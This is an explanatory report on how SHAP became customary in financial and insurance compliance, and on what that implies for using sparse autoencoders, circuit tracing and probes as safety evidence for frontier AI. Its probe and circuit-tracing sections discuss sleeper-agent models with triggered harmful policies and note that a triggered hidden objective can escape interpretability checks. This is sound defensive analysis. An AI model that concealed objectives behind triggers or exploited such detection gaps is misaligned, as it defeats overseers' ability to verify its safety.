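# What the adoption of SHAP suggests for using interpretability as evidence in frontier AI oversight

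## What do SHAP, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and probes claim to show?

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. It exists because developers design a neural network's training procedure but not the computation the network learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the outputs are good, but the finished parameters have no labels explaining what they do. A bank that scores loan applicants with such a model, or a company about to release a large language model, can therefore see the model's outputs without being able to explain them.

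SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the best-known responses to this problem, divides a single prediction among the model's inputs. It became a customary way to show that a model is "explainable" in regulated industry while researchers still disagreed about what could be concluded from its numbers. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and probes are now candidates for a similar role with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. All three methods examine a model's internal workings, and overseers (regulators, auditors and developers' own safety teams) would like to use the results as evidence that a model is safe. Whether the history of SHAP is relevant to these methods depends first on what each one computes.

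*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) places SHAP in a line of research on why a model made one particular decision. It places probes and sparse autoencoders in a later line, on how a model solves a whole class of problems.

### SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's joint winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on that rule. SHAP treats a model's input features, such as income or missed payments, as the players, and divides among them the difference between a given prediction and the model's average prediction.

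Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them, namely the features that the analyst treats as known. Its value $v(S)$ is the prediction to expect when only those features are known. With nothing known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction; with everything known, $v(N)$ is the actual prediction $f(x)$. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to decide what stands in for a "removed" feature, and there is more than one defensible way to do that. The share of feature $i$ is then

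$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in expected prediction when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the fraction in front as a probability. If the features arrive in random order, the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in expected prediction when $i$ arrives, taken across all possible orders.

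It follows that the shares add up. In any single order, each step begins where the previous one ended, so the movements together cover the whole distance from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$. Averaging over orders does not change the total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(N)-v(\emptyset) = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, once the analyst has fixed $v$, only one additive division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input gets nothing, and a feature does not lose credit when the model changes so that its contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition. Exact calculation requires $2^d$ coalition values, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP is therefore a family of methods. Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and works with any model, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision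 trees to get exact answers quickly.

For example, a hypothetical lender's model uses two features, high debt and past arrears. Half of all applicants have the first, half have the second, and the two are independent. The model predicts a 44 per cent chance of default for anyone with both and 4 per cent for everyone else, so the average prediction is 14 per cent. For an applicant with both, learning about the debt first raises the expected prediction from 14 to 24 per cent, and then learning about the arrears raises it to 44. In the reverse order, the arrears add 10 points and the debt adds 20. SHAP therefore credits each feature with the average of 10 and 20, which is 15 points. Adding both credits to the average prediction gives the applicant's prediction (14 + 15 + 15 = 44).

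The lender gets a signed number for each feature, which software usually draws as a bar chart. These numbers directly support a statement about averages: relative to the typical applicant, learning about the arrears raises this model's prediction by 15 points, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. The applicant or the bank's supervisor wants a different statement, perhaps "the model refused this person because of the arrears".

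Suppose the lender refuses everyone above 20 per cent. Clearing the arrears would have got this applicant accepted, because the model gives 4 per cent to someone with high debt and no arrears. A reader of the chart might conclude the opposite by subtracting the 15 points for arrears from 44 and getting 29. The SHAP values are correct, but they are averages over coalitions, and this reader has used them to calculate the effect of one specific change. The right way to calculate that is to change the input and run the model again.

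Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these associations are causal only under assumptions that analysts rarely state and that hold even less often. Even a correct causal account of the inputs would not explain the model's internal steps. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe SHAP as measuring how much each input matters, which is different from describing the mechanism that produces the answer.

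### Sparse autoencoders

The other three methods analyze the model's internal computations. A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers learn little from reading activations one by one, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard hypothesis, superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

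A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to pull these concepts apart again. In the basic form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe, it takes an activation vector $h$ from one place in the model, rewrites it as a longer vector $z$ (the encoder), and then tries to rebuild the original from $z$ (the decoder):

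$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the entries in $z$. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average over a large body of text. The penalty pushes most entries of $z$ to zero for any given token, and the few that remain are the active "features". Each feature corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a fixed direction in the model's activation space. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers penalise the size of the entries because a count of non-zero entries provides no useful gradient for training. Some newer variants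 drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

This loss has no term for meaning, so training produces only numbered directions. A person or another language model then looks through the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "deception". Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. An SAE carries out the decomposition. Labelling a feature is part of description, so the label is a hypothesis until someone validates it.

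For each token, an SAE returns a short list of active features with their strengths and, usually, labels. The list supports the claim that the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of these few directions, and that a given direction tends to be active on a certain kind of passage. A feature could be labelled "deception" because it is active on novels about swindlers, and it could be active whenever deception is the topic. An overseer who sees it on the list therefore can't conclude from that alone that the model is deceiving someone. Barez and colleagues propose three checks that would provide stronger evidence: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether its effects stay confined to that concept (specificity).

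Failing to find a feature is harder to interpret than finding one. If an overseer searches the features and finds nothing that resembles a hidden objective, the model may still have one. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. They argue that the apparent absence of a feature from the original does not imply that the original lacks representations that could steer it towards the behaviour. One possible reason is that the loss is averaged over a large body of text. A pattern that rarely occurs in that text adds little to the loss, so learning a feature for it does little to reduce the loss. Whatever the features leave out ends up in the reconstruction error, which is unlabelled.

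### Circuit tracing

A list of active features also does not show how one feature leads to another and eventually to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen and colleagues, describes a method for drawing those connections, developed on an 18-layer language model.

The researchers first build a replacement model. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. The MLPs are the hard part to interpret, so the researchers replace them with a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the SAE. Both use a few active features, but an SAE reconstructs an activation vector from itself, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP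 outputs of that layer and every later one.

For a chosen prompt, the researchers then hold the attention patterns at their values in the original model, along with the scaling factors that keep activations in range. They also add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder missed. Barez and colleagues explain that the replacement can then match the original's activations on that prompt exactly. The match is exact because of these corrections, so it doesn't show how much of the model's computation the readable features account for by themselves.

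Researchers build the attribution graph from this local replacement. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the scores of candidate next tokens. Its arrows show the direct influence of one node on another. The strength of an arrow between two features is the source feature's activation multiplied by how closely its output, carried forward through the frozen attention, lines up with the direction the target feature responds to. The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers prune it and group similar nodes. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, a sentence about Michael Jordan might have one feature for the man and another for sport, and the two might combine into a feature for talk about basketball.

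The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by intervening on the model. The software library *circuit-tracer*, for example, lets a user set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. If the Jordan graph is right, switching off the sport feature should make "basketball" a less likely continuation. If the word stays just as likely, either the graph has that link wrong or the model has a second route to the same word. Barez and colleagues note that such redundant routes are common in neural networks, and that components outside a circuit may still handle unusual cases.

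Circuit tracing gives an overseer a graph and, at best, a set of interventions whose results matched predictions made from it. Together they support the claim that, on one prompt, particular features contributed a given amount to the output, and that changing those features changes the output in the expected direction. A claim about how the model handles similar requests needs more evidence, since another prompt may draw on other features. A claim that the model has no hidden objective needs still more, because an objective that becomes active only when a particular trigger appears may leave no trace in graphs of prompts without that trigger. The graph also treats the model's attention to earlier tokens as fixed, so it does not explain why the model attended to those tokens.

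### Probes

A probe is the simplest of the three internal methods. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. The linear version has the form

$$\hat y=g(W h+b)$$

where $h$ is an activation vector from one layer, $W$ and $b$ are the weights that training sets, and $g$ turns the result into a probability for each class. Training needs examples that come with an answer: activations from texts that someone has marked as honest or deceptive, say. The training procedure then picks the weights that best reproduce those marks.

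What a probe can support depends heavily on its labels, which researchers sometimes obtain indirectly. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a harmful policy. The experimenters did not need examples of the harmful behaviour to build a detector. They took short exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other, and used the resulting direction as the detector. It worked well on those models, but the labels recorded only answers to a question, so the experimenters had to test separately whether the direction could detect that a model was about to defect.

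A probe's good score on fresh examples supports the claim that the activations at that layer contain information that separates the two labelled groups. That information might not be the property the labels describe. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs could succeed by detecting frequency. The model also might not use the information, since activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Researchers can test for use by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A marked change is evidence that the information matters, but no change is inconclusive because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

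Barez and colleagues approve of using probes to find out whether information is present, to triage, and to suggest hypotheses that other experiments can test. Their list of inappropriate uses includes judging a model's alignment or safety from probing results, and concluding from a probe's low accuracy that the model does not encode a property. An overseer who took a low score from a deception probe as proof of honesty would be judging safety from a probing result. Probes are better suited to detection. A filter that sends suspicious conversations to a human reviewer needs a score that rises when a conversation warrants review, and it hardly matters whether the model uses the information or only contains it.

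### Faithfulness and validity

An overseer can draw a wrong conclusion from a method's output in two ways. The explanation may lack faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. The output may also lack validity, which is how well it supports the particular claim that someone draws from it.

Researchers can measure faithfulness, at least in part. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing the importance that a method assigns to a component with the measured effect of replacing that component's activations. If the two rise and fall together across many inputs, the attributions are faithful in this sense. They also use the term "causal validity" for whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific for a behaviour. This covers only claims about what causes a behaviour that researchers have already picked out, but safety claims often concern behaviour that nobody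 has yet observed.

A method can have either of these two properties without the other. In the lender's case, the SHAP values were exact, but the conclusion that clearing the arrears would not have helped was false. A probe may be a valid basis for raising an alarm even though it describes nothing about how the model works. Calling SHAP or an SAE valid therefore makes little sense without naming the claim, and evidence that a method is valid for one claim does not necessarily show that it is valid for a larger one.

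The two claims overseers care about also differ in how easily an auditor can check them. An auditor with access to the lender's model can test "refused because of the arrears" in a few seconds by changing the arrears input and looking at the new prediction. No comparable test exists for "the model has no hidden objective", because that claim covers prompts nobody has tried and internal representations nobody has labelled.

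## How far did SHAP become a compliance standard, and what keeps it in place?

Calling a method a "compliance standard" can mean four things. The law may require it. Regulators may name it in nonbinding guidance. Compliance staff may put its output in their files because their peers usually do. Or software may supply it by default.

If a legal mandate made SHAP a standard, overseers of frontier AI could avoid a repeat by drafting their own rules more carefully. Careful drafting won't be enough if SHAP became standard through custom and convenience, because a method can become entrenched without any rule requiring it.

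### The law

Financial regulators generally expect firms to understand their models but let them choose the method. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with financial supervisors. It reviews six guidance documents on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and reports that only a few national authorities have such guidance. Only a couple of the documents mention explainability explicitly. The others imply it by requiring, for example, that a board understand a model well enough to challenge it and that validators judge whether the model is conceptually sound.

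The main US guidance on bank models could not have named SHAP, because it dates from April 2011, six years before Lundberg and Lee published the method. The Central Bank of the UAE has the strictest rule on models bought from suppliers. A bank that does not fully understand such a model must not consider it fit for purpose. A bank could meet all of these expectations with a small decision tree, without computing a Shapley value. Even the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular on credit refusals, which requires specific reasons, does not prescribe a method for finding them.

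We found no binding rule that requires SHAP by name, but confirming that none exists would take a line-by-line search of the detailed rulebooks of the European Central Bank, the European Banking Authority, Singapore's central bank and the US federal agencies.

The nearest thing to a mandate comes from drug manufacturing. In July 2025 European regulators published *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines that drug makers have to meet in production. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of regulators that extends well beyond the European Union. The draft covers machine-learning models in critical applications, such as a classifier that accepts or rejects products. Under the draft, the system should record which features contributed to each decision during testing.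 Manufacturers should, "where applicable", highlight the key factors with feature attribution, such as SHAP or LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), or with visual tools such as heat maps. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one data point. Manufacturers should review the features before approving the test results.

This "should" is firmer than the wording in finance, but it does not require manufacturers to use SHAP. They could use LIME or a heat map instead, or argue that the clause does not apply. The draft has detailed provisions on the model's accuracy and the independence of its test data, but none on the accuracy of the attributions.

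The text may still change. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, found no final version as of 11 August 2026 and reported that the EMA aimed to deliver one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. The main dispute is over a different clause, which keeps generative AI out of critical applications. The EMA said on the page for its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, held in June and July 2026, that it was still considering respondents' comments on this clause. If the final version allows language models in critical applications, the clause on attribution would cover them too. Drapeau argues that SHAP and LIME can be useful where the relationship between inputs and outputs is tractable enough, but that applying the same expectation to a large language model is a different problem.

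### Official guidance

Insurance supervisors have published the most prominent guidance that names SHAP. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) issues core principles for insurance regulation and papers on how to apply them. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) states that supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully. It suggests that insurers could deploy only simple models, or use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. Alternatively, the deployment of a complex system "could be conditional" on the insurer also using a tool that helps to explain it, such as Shapley values or LIME.

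An insurer that takes either of the first two routes does not need Shapley values. The IAIS warns that the explanation tools used in the third have limitations, which insurers need to consider and document. Where the risks are high or the tools have limitations, it suggests that insurers could consider a simpler model instead.

The paper's examples are less cautious. A table of "appropriate" approaches pairs SHAP with underwriting and includes a sentence telling the customer that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. SHAP produces signed amounts relative to an average prediction, so to get these percentages someone has to drop the signs and divide each amount by the total. A customer who reads "40 per cent" can't tell whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium, or relative to whom. For the loan applicant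 with high debt and past arrears, the same conversion would give 50 per cent to each, and the applicant still wouldn't learn that clearing the arrears alone would have led to acceptance.

The examples are also inconsistent, which makes them hard to treat as instructions. The IAIS illustrates SHAP with claims processing and LIME with underwriting in the text, but in the table it illustrates SHAP with underwriting and a decision tree with claims processing.

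Some respondents to the consultation nevertheless thought the draft would impose burdensome requirements. The IAIS replied in its *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper* (2025) that the paper introduces no new standards and provides "guidance, not checklists". That accurately describes the paper's legal status, but it may not change how insurers behave. A national supervisor can use the paper as a guide to good practice, so an insurer that expects an inspection has a reason to do what the table shows.

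Official documents also borrow from one another. Two months after the IAIS paper came out, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduced both its passage on conditional deployment and its sentence about the premium, this time for financial regulators in general. A supervisor who reads both documents will see SHAP named twice, although the second mention adds no new evidence that SHAP is right for the job. The new material is in a list of five limits that affect explanation techniques:

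- Inaccuracy: an explanation may not faithfully represent what the model did.
- Instability: a small change in the input can lead to a drastically different explanation.
- Inability to generalise: an explanation may not hold for a broader population or data set.
- No ground truth: there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- Misleading interpretations: a misleading explanation can look plausible.

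The lack of ground truth weakens the IAIS's advice to document the limits of the tools. An insurer can easily record that SHAP has limits, but it has no agreed way to measure how far off a particular chart is.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who give their own views and not those of the BIS, don't present SHAP as the only option. They suggest that a layperson may get more from a counterfactual explanation, such as that the bank would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15 per cent lower. They also think regulators may need to accept some better-performing complex models despite their limited explainability, provided firms add adequate safeguards.

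### Custom

The best figures on what firms do come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. The 118 firms that responded included 50 UK banks and 19 insurers. Three quarters of the firms were using AI, and 81 per cent of those used some explainability method. The most popular methods were feature importance, which gives a general ranking of a model's inputs (72 per cent), and SHAP (64 per cent).

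The Bank does not state what the last two percentages are shares of. They can't be shares of all 118 respondents, because then 85 firms would have used feature importance, but only about 72 firms (81 per cent of the AI users) had any explainability method. About 57 firms used SHAP (48 per cent of all respondents) if the base is firms that use AI, or about 46 (39 per cent) if it is firms with an explainability method. On either reading, SHAP was a common tool in UK finance by 2024, though saying that 64 per cent of firms used it would overstate its use.

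These percentages count firms, not models. The median large UK bank had 39 uses for AI, and it would count as a SHAP user if it ran SHAP on just one of them. The figures also don't distinguish between a firm whose data scientists use SHAP to debug a fraud detector and one whose compliance officers file SHAP charts for the regulator. Over half of the firms used three or more explainability methods, so SHAP is often used alongside others.

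A smaller survey gives more reason to doubt that compliance is the main use. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved an explainability method. Respondents could name several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to enhance trust and 18 to debug a model. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations.

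These respondents also did not agree on a tool. Feature attribution was the most popular class of method, but its 24 mentions were split across 16 techniques. Each technique had at least one mention, so none could have had more than nine. At most about a quarter of the respondents therefore mentioned SHAP, unless the researchers counted its variants separately.

The two surveys' results probably differ because different kinds of people answered them. Many of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents may never have dealt with a financial regulator, and 34 people are too few for precise percentages in any case. Their answers count against the idea that SHAP dominates explainability work everywhere, but they provide little evidence about its use in bank compliance departments.

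Establishing that SHAP charts are customary in compliance files would require checking a sample of the files. Until then, there is testimony from people who advise financial firms. In *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI*, Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock (2022) wrote that SHAP's basis in game theory and the attention of supervisors, among other favourable features, had "surely" made it one of the standard approaches. The three worked for the consultancy Bain, the accounting firm EY and the chip maker NVIDIA, all of which sell to banks, so their paper is better evidence of what suppliers were telling banks in 2022 than of what the banks had in their files. The paper is more than advertising, though, because they also described SHAP as a way of compensating for missing transparency and warned that it adds another model to the workflow, with its own risks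 and costs.

The actuarial profession has linked SHAP to compliance more directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for C-Level Executives in Insurance* (2024), a discussion paper from the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), presents explainable AI as an aid to meeting the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, and offers a toolbox that includes SHAP and LIME. An executive who reads it could easily conclude that the law expects such a tool, although the AAE is a professional body and its paper is not binding.

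### Software

SHAP comes closest to being a software default for models made of decision trees. The main SHAP library is free, and XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used libraries for gradient boosting (a technique that combines many small decision trees), can compute SHAP values without it. TreeSHAP is exact and fast for these models, which are also the ones UK financial firms use most. Gradient boosting accounted for 32 per cent of the AI uses in the Bank of England's survey, against 10 per cent for transformers. Cloud providers have also adopted SHAP. Amazon, for example, built a version of Kernel SHAP into SageMaker Clarify, its tool for explaining models and checking them for bias.

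SHAP is a "default" only in a fairly weak sense. A developer still has to request the values, and can try another method with the same free software. But a bank with a gradient-boosted credit model can get SHAP values with very little extra work, while most alternatives would take more.

### Tool lock-in

No known rule requires SHAP, so a firm that finds a better method can in principle switch to it at once. Tool lock-in occurs when a method stays in use because it is hard to replace, whatever its merits. SHAP would become harder to replace in stages, beginning before the firm has much evidence about any method.

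Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents why they had picked a particular method. Eighteen of the 34 (52.9 per cent) cited ease of implementation or documentation, 16 (47.1 per cent) cited popularity, and 10 (29.4 per cent) cited rigorous research backing. Respondents could select more than one answer, so someone who valued rigour may have valued ease too. The answers also cover explainability methods of every kind, not SHAP in particular.

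Other answers in the survey suggest why popularity counted for so much. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. For someone in that position, choosing the popular tool is reasonable because it has more tutorials and colleagues can help when something goes wrong. Each person who chooses it makes it a little more popular for the next, and none of them has to learn whether its explanations are accurate.

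Reliance on outside suppliers also makes SHAP harder to replace. In the UK survey, a third of AI uses came from third parties, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Firms understood these models less well than their own, and only 34 per cent of firms claimed a complete understanding of the AI technologies they used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that suppliers may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works. Kernel SHAP has a practical advantage here, separate from its accuracy, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A bank can therefore run it on a product whose workings the supplier keeps secret, whereas a method that examines the model's internal computations would need the supplier's cooperation.

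Some suppliers also profit from SHAP's weaknesses. SHAP is slow to compute on large data sets, and Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues recommend parallel computing on graphics processors, which NVIDIA makes. They say that such hardware can cut the time needed to train and explain one machine-learning investment approach from days to minutes, though this is a vendor's claim and not an independent measurement. A bank that has bought hardware to speed up SHAP has one more reason to keep using the method.

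Meanwhile, staff and examiners learn to read SHAP's output. In Europe, part of this training came from FIN-TECH, an EU-funded programme on financial technology for supervisors, companies and universities. One of its teaching cases, described by Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues, used SHAP values to explain a credit-risk model's output for each borrower, then grouped borrowers with similar explanations. Bank of England researchers had already tried this method, and their published work inspired the case. FIN-TECH presented it at workshops for supervisory authorities, central banks and companies across Europe, and the project's evaluation placed it among the most successful and popular cases.

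American insurance regulators have had similar lessons. On 24 February 2026 the robotics and AI researcher Raymond Sheh, speaking in a personal capacity, gave a talk to a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the US state regulators. His slides, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), introduce the formula by dividing among three rowers the distance their kayak travels. They then explain how to read the usual SHAP charts, some taken from a Swiss actuarial paper, *SHAP for Actuaries*.

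Sheh spent much of the talk on SHAP's limits. He noted that SHAP may query the model about impossible cases, such as a one-year-old who is six feet tall, and asked the regulators whether they could define what a "good" or "bad" chart looks like. Training like this should make examiners more critical of SHAP, but it also makes SHAP more convenient to submit, since a firm can expect the examiner to know how to read its charts. With a newer method, the firm would have to explain it first.

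Once a lender adopts SHAP, it accumulates records that depend on the method. Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues argue that a bank must be able to reproduce a model's past results, which for a self-learning model means archiving its data history, parameters and metadata. SHAP adds to the archive because its values also depend on the reference data and on what the analyst substitutes for a removed feature. After a few years, a lender that has kept all of this has a series of comparable charts, and a validator can ask why arrears count for twice as much as they did last year. Template letters to customers may use the same figures. If the lender changes methods, the series ends and it has to rewrite those templates.

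Finally, whoever proposes a replacement for SHAP has to justify it. Banks already face this burden when they change the models that determine how much capital they must hold. According to Fritz-Morgenthal and colleagues, the work of getting these changes approved limits how often a bank can make them, unless it has a lighter process for immaterial changes. They also describe SHAP as a model in its own right, and a bank that accepts this description would have to validate SHAP's replacement too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that existing guidance leaves it unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. That uncertainty may lead a cautious manager to keep SHAP.

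The lack of ground truth makes replacing SHAP even harder to justify. A risk manager who proposes a method she believes is more accurate has no universally accepted metric to show that it is. The same is true of SHAP, but SHAP is already approved. A new method may also give different reasons for old decisions, which the lender would then have to explain. For example, the lender may have told an applicant, based on SHAP, that debt was the main reason for a refusal, while the new method identifies the arrears instead.

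Much of this account is inference from how banks and supervisors work. The surveys show why people choose explainability methods and how many firms use SHAP, but they did not follow firms that tried to give it up. The UK firms with three or more methods show that SHAP does not exclude other methods. Firms may still be locked in to SHAP, because they can add a method without retiring it or changing the old charts and templates. But the difficulty of replacing SHAP need not prevent a firm from checking its explanations against another method.

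SHAP may also persist because it is good at some things. For example, a developer who wants to see which inputs a gradient-boosted model relies on may have no better option. But a lender who wants to know whether an applicant would have got the loan without the arrears can rerun the model with them removed. If the lender's file contains a SHAP chart instead, habit is a likelier reason than merit.

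## What was known about SHAP's validity when it was adopted, and what came later?

Firms that adopted SHAP in its first two years had little to judge it by except the May 2017 paper in which Lundberg and Lee introduced it. Critical papers began to appear in 2019, and the most general negative results followed in 2022 and 2023. The insurance supervisors' paper and the draft rules for drug makers, which both name SHAP, date from 2025, so their drafters could have read all of this work.

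### The evidence in 2017

Lundberg and Lee based their case mainly on their uniqueness theorem, which they used to argue that rival methods such as LIME broke at least one of its three conditions. The theorem takes the value function $v$ as given, so it does not help anyone choose one. It also has no bearing on what a reader may conclude from the shares.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also reports two small studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. In the first, 30 people learned about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They then divided the 2 points for a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point because the score treats them alike.

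In the second study, 52 people read about three men who together earned five dollars because the best of them had answered five questions correctly. The second man had four right answers and the third had none. SHAP gives the first man three dollars, the average of the five he adds if he joins before the second man and the one he adds if he joins after. It gives the second man two dollars and the third nothing. Lundberg and Lee found that SHAP matched the most common human answer in each study much more closely than the other methods did.

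The participants in both studies knew the whole rule and had only two or three inputs to consider. The studies therefore tested whether SHAP divides credit the way people do when they already understand the model. An applicant or a bank examiner reads a SHAP chart because they don't understand the model. Both stories also made it obvious what a "missing" input meant (no fever, or a man who did not take part), so the studies didn't address what to substitute for a removed feature.

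A third experiment came closer to testing faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee used attributions to choose which 20 per cent of an image's pixels to erase so that a neural network would read a handwritten 8 as a 3. Over 20 images, the methods that estimated SHAP values more accurately did better. This was reasonable evidence for a new research method, but none of it concerned lending or any other decision that a regulator would review.

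### Competing definitions, 2019–2020

The first major criticism was that "the SHAP value" of a feature could mean several different numbers. Two definitions of $v$ are common. The conditional one averages the model's predictions over people who share the known values. The interventional one keeps the known values and draws the others from the population at large, whether or not the combination ever occurs:

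$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. The two definitions agree when the features are independent, as high debt and past arrears were in the earlier example. Features in credit data are often correlated, in which case the definitions can give different results.

Suppose a risk score is 1 for applicants who have missed a payment (flag 1) and 0 for everyone else. The lender also records whether an applicant's card is over its limit (flag 2), but the score ignores this. Half of all applicants have both flags and half have neither. An applicant with both scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average, so the SHAP values for the two flags must add up to 0.5.

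| Flags known | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flag 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Flag 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The definitions differ only in the third row. Under the conditional definition, learning that the card is over its limit reveals that the applicant has also missed a payment, so the expected score rises to 1. Under the interventional definition, flag 1 still takes its population average. Each flag's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. The interventional shares are

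$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

and the conditional shares are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

The right way to divide credit between the two flags depends on what "the reason for the high score" means. If it means what the formula used, the missed payment is the only reason and the interventional shares are right, because changing flag 2 would not move the score. If it means the facts that would lead someone to expect a high score, the two flags are interchangeable and equal shares make sense.

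A letter to a refused applicant presumably needs the first meaning, but an auditor looking for discrimination might want the second. Suppose flag 2 recorded membership of a protected group. The formula never uses flag 2, so interventional SHAP would give it zero, even though the score separates the two groups perfectly. Conditional SHAP would give it 0.25. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes some researchers who value a method that can expose proxies, as in redlining, and others who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output.

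Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but to make them computable it allowed the analyst to assume that the features are independent. Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP, the paper's best-known algorithm, therefore approximates the interventional quantity. For the applicant with two flags, the paper's definition gives the flags 0.25 each, while Kernel SHAP gives them 0.5 and 0. Kumar and colleagues class the standard TreeSHAP as conditional, but it relies on information inside the trees, so it would assign zero to a flag that the trees never use.

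They call the choice a catch-22. The interventional definition requires running the model on people who cannot exist, such as an applicant with a missed payment whose card is under its limit. The model has learned little about such cases, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation for a real applicant. The conditional definition avoids these cases but requires the analyst to build a second model of how all the features relate to each other.

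The conditional shares also depend on what the analyst counts as a feature. Return to the applicant with high debt and past arrears, who got 15 points for each. Suppose the lender adds a "sent to collections" field that always matches the arrears field. No prediction changes. With three features to share the credit, however, Kumar and colleagues' formulas for a redundant feature give

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac13(10)+\tfrac23(20)\approx 16.7,\qquad \phi_{\text{arrears}}=\phi_{\text{collections}}=\tfrac13(10)+\tfrac16(20)\approx 6.7$$

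Debt and arrears were tied before, but now debt looks two and a half times as important. A lender that reports only the top reason would name debt, because of a field that added no information.

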